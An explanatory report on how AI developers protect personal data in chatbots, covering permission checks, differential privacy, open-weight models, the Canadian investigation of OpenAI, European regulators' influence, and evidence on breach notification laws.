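For the payroll file, the most direct safeguard is the permission check that keeps a document out of the model's input unless the employee is allowed to open it. Adding noise to the search is a poor substitute. *ScoreShield* (2026) applies differential privacy to the scores that measure how well each document matches a question. In one test, answer accuracy fell from about 55% to 39% at ε = 1, below the 46% baseline. Accuracy recovered to between 52% and 55% at ε = 100, but the privacy guarantee at that setting is so weak that it is meaningless. Noise may be useful when outsiders can query a confidential collection, but an employer that knows who is allowed to open the payroll file can enforce that rule directly.

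Separating users' data protects against mix-ups like the stranger's diagnosis. The service labels each conversation with its owner's account and returns only those that match the logged-in user. A second check just before display can catch errors in that matching, and OpenAI added one for cached data after the March 2023 fault. A provider can also encrypt each account's conversations with a different key, so that a conversation loaded into the wrong account is unreadable.

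Conversations that a provider uses for training need further protection because they leave the user's account. Before training, OpenAI disconnects them from accounts and filters out identifying information. If a user has typed her name and diagnosis into the chat, she depends on the filter to remove them.

Keeping conversations for less time reduces the damage when other safeguards fail. If a service with steady traffic keeps them for 30 days instead of two years, a leak of its whole archive exposes about one twenty-fourth as many conversations. This would have helped in a case like the 302.ai leak, but it does not affect what a model has already memorised. Deleting logs also destroys evidence, so a provider may be unable to work out whom a fault affected, or to tell someone the chatbot has falsely accused whether it repeated the accusation to others.

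### What survives when the weights are public

A developer that publishes its weights gives up control over the software around the model, so many of these safeguards do not go with it:

| Safeguard | Example leak it mainly addresses | Does it survive publication? |
|---|---|---|
| Excluding, masking and deduplicating text | Recited address | Yes |
| Differential privacy and the Goldfish objective | Recited address | Yes |
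| Refusal training | Recited address | At first, but further training can weaken it |
| Unlearning | Recited address | Perhaps, if the information doesn't return |
| Output filters and name blocks | Recited address, false crime | No |
| Permission checks | Payroll file | No, each deployer needs its own |
| Account separation and short retention | Stranger's diagnosis | No, each deployer needs its own |

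A provider that keeps its weights private can respond to a complaint by adding a filter the same day. The developer of an open model cannot recall downloaded copies, so protection during training matters more. Outsiders can also test that protection more thoroughly, because no filter hides the model's output.

Borkar and colleagues found that some email addresses they could not extract from a model at one stage of training became extractable after it trained on similar addresses. When they removed the overlapping text and repeated the training, they could no longer extract 167 of the 177 such addresses. A company that fine-tunes an open model on its customers' emails might therefore expose strangers' addresses from the original training data, even if the developer's tests had found no leak.

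## Does legal liability change what developers build?

OpenAI retired GPT-4 in April 2025, while four Canadian regulators were investigating how the company had trained it. OpenAI had better models to sell by then, so the retirement is poor evidence that privacy law changed anything. Many safeguards are also hard to attribute to the law, because a company may add them to please customers or avoid bad press.

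The best evidence of legal influence is a measure that a court or regulator ordered, or that a company promised during a case. A measure that appeared soon after legal pressure is weaker evidence, and weaker still if the company also had an obvious commercial reason for it.

### The Canadian investigation

In April 2023 Canada's federal privacy commissioner began investigating OpenAI after someone complained that it had used their personal information without consent. The regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta joined a month later. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, published on 6 May 2026, gives their findings on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The regulators interviewed OpenAI's staff and tested ChatGPT, but the company didn't let them examine its systems, so much of the evidence is OpenAI's own account.

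The regulators accepted that building a chatbot is a legitimate purpose and requires a great deal of text, but they objected to how much personal information that text contained. More than 99% of the data for the main stage of training came from public websites. OpenAI left out a few categories, such as pornographic sites, but kept social media and websites aimed at children. The regulators called this collection overbroad and found that OpenAI had no valid consent for it. They were more lenient about training on users' conversations, because OpenAI used only a small share of them, detached them from accounts and removed some identifiers. Even so, the federal, British Columbian and Albertan regulators thought OpenAI should have asked users for express consent.

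OpenAI reported that its training to refuse requests for private information worked in 98% of internal tests for GPT-3.5 and 100% for GPT-4, but it gave the three regulators no evidence to support these figures. OpenAI had no way to measure whether ChatGPT would repeat opinions or rumours about people. The regulators also found that OpenAI needed express consent before ChatGPT disclosed sensitive information, or information that people would not reasonably expect it to disclose. They put personal information about anyone who isn't a public figure in the second group. On that reasoning, the chatbot in the first example should not have given out the woman's address without her express consent. The regulators did not consider whether such an answer is a reportable breach.

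The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) explains that OpenAI had tested its models on subjects such as mathematics and history but had never assessed the accuracy of their answers about people. Its warnings to users were not prominent enough, and GPT-3.5 gave them no sources to check. OpenAI replied that nobody had concrete evidence of a systemic problem with false personal information, which is not very reassuring because the company had not measured it.

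The regulators also concluded that OpenAI could have trained the two models less invasively at a comparable cost, citing a tool it has since developed to mask personal information in training text. This reasoning relies on hindsight, because the tool uses context to distinguish private individuals from public figures and fictional characters, and a detector that good may not have been available when OpenAI trained GPT-3.5. But OpenAI could have left out children's websites without inventing anything new.

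### What OpenAI changed

Some of OpenAI's changes are much easier to attribute to the law than others:

| Change | When | Connection with the law |
|---|---|---|
| Account setting that stops training on chats | April 2023 | Followed Italy's temporary ban by weeks |
| Same choice without losing chat history | April 2024 | Came during the Canadian investigation |
| Web search with links to sources | During the investigation | Helps with accuracy, but also makes a better product |
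| Masking personal information in training text | During the investigation | OpenAI presented it in response to the regulators' preliminary report |
| Warning signed-out users about training before their first message | Due by August 2026 | OpenAI promised it to the regulators |
| Testing a refusal to give the names or birth dates of public figures' children | Due by November 2026 | OpenAI promised it to the regulators |

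Privacy International credits the Italian authority with the option to keep conversations out of training, but the Canadian report shows that it developed gradually and began earlier. Users could opt out by asking OpenAI's support staff from November 2022 and by filling in a form from February 2023, a month before the Italian ban. After the ban, OpenAI added a switch to the account settings, but until April 2024 anyone who used it also lost their chat history. By October 2023 only a negligible number of Canadian users had opted out, so the option did little to reduce what a model could memorise.

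The masking tool is the most important change for memorised data. OpenAI told the regulators that the tool found 98% to 99% of personal details in a public benchmark, with a false positive rate of 3% to 6%. OpenAI had first fine-tuned the tool on a small part of that benchmark, which makes the test easier. When Uppala tested OpenAI's publicly released filter on other kinds of text, it mostly scored much lower.

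Masking names does little to attract customers to a chatbot, and it might remove useful facts. Legal pressure is therefore a plausible explanation for the tool, though OpenAI may also have wanted to protect its reputation. European authorities were investigating the company over the same period, so outsiders cannot tell how much the Canadian case contributed.

OpenAI agreed to deadlines for its commitments. On the day of the report, it would publish a blog post for Canadians about its privacy practices. Within three months, it would explain its training sources more fully and show signed-out users the warning. Within six months, it would make exports of personal data easier to read, report on its controls over old training datasets and test the refusal to name children. It must send the regulators quarterly reports, with evidence, until it has met every commitment.

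Most of these promises concern what OpenAI tells people about its practices. The test involving children could change ChatGPT's answers, but none of them requires OpenAI to remove anything from a trained model. The company told the regulators that making a model unlearn someone's data was not currently feasible, so it still responds to deletion requests with filters.

### Where the four regulators differed

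The federal commissioner considered the complaint well founded but "conditionally resolved". OpenAI had retired the two models, masked much of the personal information in its newer training data and promised to explain itself better. The public had also learned more about AI since 2022. Given these changes, the commissioner accepted that OpenAI could rely on implied consent to train future models on public web pages.

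The regulators of British Columbia and Alberta reached the opposite conclusion about consent because their statutes are more specific. Without express consent, a company generally has to show that people voluntarily gave it their information for an obvious purpose, or that it notified them and gave them a chance to refuse. OpenAI had met neither condition for the people named on scraped web pages. Better safeguards and greater public awareness could not substitute for meeting one, so both regulators left the issue unresolved, and they declined to rule on models they had not examined.

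Quebec's regulator considered three issues conditionally resolved: the purpose of the training, people's rights and OpenAI's accountability. It did not consider consent or data retention resolved, and it made no finding on accuracy or openness. Since September 2023, Quebec law has required privacy settings to offer the highest protection by default, but OpenAI trained on ChatGPT conversations unless users switched this off. OpenAI argued that the rule covered only disclosing information to outsiders, and that training was an internal use. The regulator answered that training can lead a model to disclose one user's information to another. None of OpenAI's promises to the four regulators would change the default.

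These differences affect what a developer gains from a safeguard. Under the federal approach, masking most personal information helped OpenAI show that its training could be lawful. In British Columbia and Alberta, the remaining information still needs consent that OpenAI has almost no way to obtain. A developer therefore has less legal reason to mask 90% of the names in those provinces, unless it expects the regulator to take the masking into account when deciding what to do about the rest.

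### Ireland's talks with developers

Ireland's Data Protection Commission tries to influence products before they reach the public. Its supervision staff hold voluntary talks with companies about planned products, separately from formal inquiries. In a review of this work published in September 2026, the Commission compares the talks to a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out products under supervision.

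Between 2021 and 2025, Ireland's Data Protection Commission discussed about 180 AI products and services with companies including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most of these discussions ended with recommendations. The Commission (2026) says the discussions led to significant improvements in the legal basis for processing, transparency, data minimisation and the protection of children. According to Linkomies, in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, AI accounts for 25% of the Commission's dealings with companies, and generative products account for 79% of that share.

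These figures measure the authority's activity but don't show how the products would have differed without it. The regulator is also judging its own success. According to Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, 72% of the supervision staff's decisions involved transparency. A clearer privacy notice may help someone object to training, but it does not stop a model from outputting their address. Data minimisation could prevent that if it keeps their details out of the training text.

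Companies often approach the regulator themselves. Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report* counts 1,222 supervision engagements in 2025, of which 498 concerned multinational technology companies. The companies initiated 43% of these and the Commission initiated the rest. A developer that asks for advice before launch presumably expects the law to matter, although it may only want reassurance about a design it has already chosen.

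A more specific example came in December, when the Data Protection Commission announced that several companies had promised not to train on private communications. The companies had planned to use messages that their AI agents or similar tools could reach, but dropped the plan after extensive talks. The Commission had told them that such training violates the GDPR. This is strong evidence of legal influence because both the original plan and the reason for abandoning it are known. The promises also protect people who write to a user without knowing that an agent can read their messages. However, the announcement does not name the companies, so outsiders cannot check whether they keep their promises.

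The UK regulator has obtained similar promises. SC Media UK's *UK privacy watchdog secures AI company commitments on data protection* reports that ten developers, including Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI, agreed to improve transparency, make it easier for people to use their rights and assess safeguards more rigorously. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* says the companies "have made, or committed to make" changes, which leaves unclear how many were already in place. The regulator also set out its expectations of developers, which Jameson's *Mind the gap* finds broadly in line with the EU's, with differences in areas such as documentation.

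### Delayed launches and abandoned training

Some companies have postponed AI products in Europe, citing data protection. Google delayed the EU launch of its chatbot Bard in June 2023 after the Irish data protection authority complained that it had received too little information. Google launched it a month later with clearer privacy information and more user controls. The delay itself did not make the model less likely to repeat its training text.

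Meta's case went further because it affected the training data. Simmons & Simmons' *DPC 2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes a platform that paused its plans to train language models on users' public content after the Irish authority intervened. Meta had announced such a pause in June 2024 and said it could not launch its Meta AI assistant in Europe for the time being. It released the assistant there in March 2025 and began training on European users' public posts that May. By then it had made it easier for people to object and given them longer notice. The Irish authority also listed measures to de-identify the data and filter the model's output.

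The pause delayed Meta's training on this data by nearly a year, and the regulator's intervention is well documented. It is harder to judge how much the law contributed to the assistant's late launch. Meta wanted looser rules and had an interest in blaming regulation for the delay. It also released the assistant before it resumed the training, so it could launch without the European posts.

In the clearest case, the Irish authority asked the High Court in August 2024 to stop X from using people's public posts to train Grok. According to William Fry, this was the first time the authority had used that power. X undertook to suspend the processing of specified data and later agreed to make the undertaking permanent. But the undertaking covered only that data, so it did not necessarily change how X would train later models. In April 2025 the authority opened an inquiry into the use of Europeans'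 public posts to train Grok.

### Filters, tests and claims of anonymity

Lawyers and engineers often suspect that liability encourages the cheapest safeguard that a regulator can see. Suppose that a provider faces a 10% chance of a €5 million penalty for leaking personal data, and that either a filter or retraining would reduce this to 2%. The expected saving is the same for both:

(10% − 2%) × €5,000,000 = €400,000

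A provider then has reason to buy a €100,000 filter, but not to spend several million euros retraining a large model. A regulator who tests only the public chatbot may be unable to tell which the provider chose.

Companies' use of filters to deal with complaints is well documented. OpenAI blocks people's verified details, and the company in the Hamm case filtered out the German word for "specialist". It is reasonable to argue, but not established, that companies use filters mainly because they are cheap and visible. The masking tool is evidence against the strongest version of this argument, since OpenAI also changed its training data while under investigation. Masking text for the next model is still much cheaper than retraining the current one, so legal pressure may affect future models more than those already in use.

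The 72-hour deadline for reporting a breach could also give developers a reason to avoid searching their logs, or to delete them early. It seems to give them less reason to avoid testing for memorisation. If an authorised employee extracts a phone number in a test, no outsider has received it, so the test alone does not show that a breach has happened. But if the provider then searched its logs and found that the chatbot had given the number to users, the 72 hours could begin, provided such answers count as breaches.

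No published evidence shows a developer avoiding tests for this reason. OpenAI's lack of measurements for rumours and false statements about people is consistent with the theory, but equally consistent with ordinary neglect. After the investigation began, OpenAI introduced evaluations for GPT-5 that include factual questions about people and biographies of notable figures. These evaluations won't show how the model treats a private person, but legal pressure in this case coincided with more testing.

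Regulators can also weaken the incentive to avoid finding out about leaks. Arthur Cox reports that the Irish data protection authority has started checking whether organisations record all their breaches, including those they don't have to report. A provider without such records could be in trouble even if none of its leaks had to be reported.

Under the EDPB's opinion, a developer that claims its model is anonymous, and therefore outside the GDPR, needs documents showing that personal data is very unlikely to come out of it. This gives developers a reason to test their models, but whether they test more because of it is unknown. They might also choose tests that their models are likely to pass, such as searching only for long memorised passages.

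In Canada, the federal commissioner accepted OpenAI's documented internal tests of the masking tool as part of the case for implied consent. Other developers can reasonably conclude that measuring a safeguard and showing a regulator the results can help them. The commissioner would have given them a better incentive by having outsiders run the tests.

### What notification laws did to identity theft

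Research on breach notification laws predates chatbots and mostly concerns the United States, where states introduced their laws in different years. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, used these differences to estimate the laws' effect. They analysed identity theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, comparing how the numbers changed in states that had adopted a law and in states that had not yet done so. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. Breaches accounted for at most 35% of identity thefts with a known cause, so this amounts to roughly 2% of all identity theft:

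6.1% × 0.35 ≈ 2.1%

The true effect could be somewhat larger, because a breach notice may prompt victims to report a theft they would otherwise have missed. But many victims never learn how a thief got their data, which makes any estimate uncertain.

Bisogni and Asghari revisited the question in *More Than a Suspect* (2020), using data from 2005 to 2017, and also found that the laws slightly reduced identity theft. States with more breaches tended to have more identity thefts, largely because they had more people.

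A small reduction in identity theft could come from better security or from people protecting themselves after a notice, for example by freezing their credit. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment in Securing Their Digital Infrastructure?* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) looked for the effect on security by tracking the web server software of more than 200,000 organisations. The laws led companies to run modestly newer software. Server software is only one part of security, so companies may have made other improvements that the study could not detect.

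Many state breach notification laws exempt encrypted data, which gives companies a reason to encrypt. Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, found no fall in publicised data losses at hospitals that adopted encryption software. Losses from internal fraud and missing equipment increased. Encryption does not stop an employee who has the password, and hospitals may have become less careful after adopting it. An exemption for chatbots with an output filter could have a similar result if providers then paid less attention to what their models had memorised.

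These findings apply best to leaks of stored data. If a fault exposes thousands of conversations, as in the third example, the provider can identify the accounts and notify their owners, much as a bank does after a hack. In the payroll example, the employees can watch their credit reports for signs of misuse of their Social Security numbers.

The reasons to expect notification laws to reduce leaks apply much less well to text a model has memorised. The provider may not know that its chatbot has recited a woman's address, and the state laws in California, New York and Texas would not require it to tell her. If she did receive a notice, she could not change her address as easily as she could replace a bank card. She also isn't a customer, so she can't punish the provider by leaving. No study appears to have measured whether notification laws reduce leaks from language models, and measuring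 this would be difficult while the number of such leaks is unknown.
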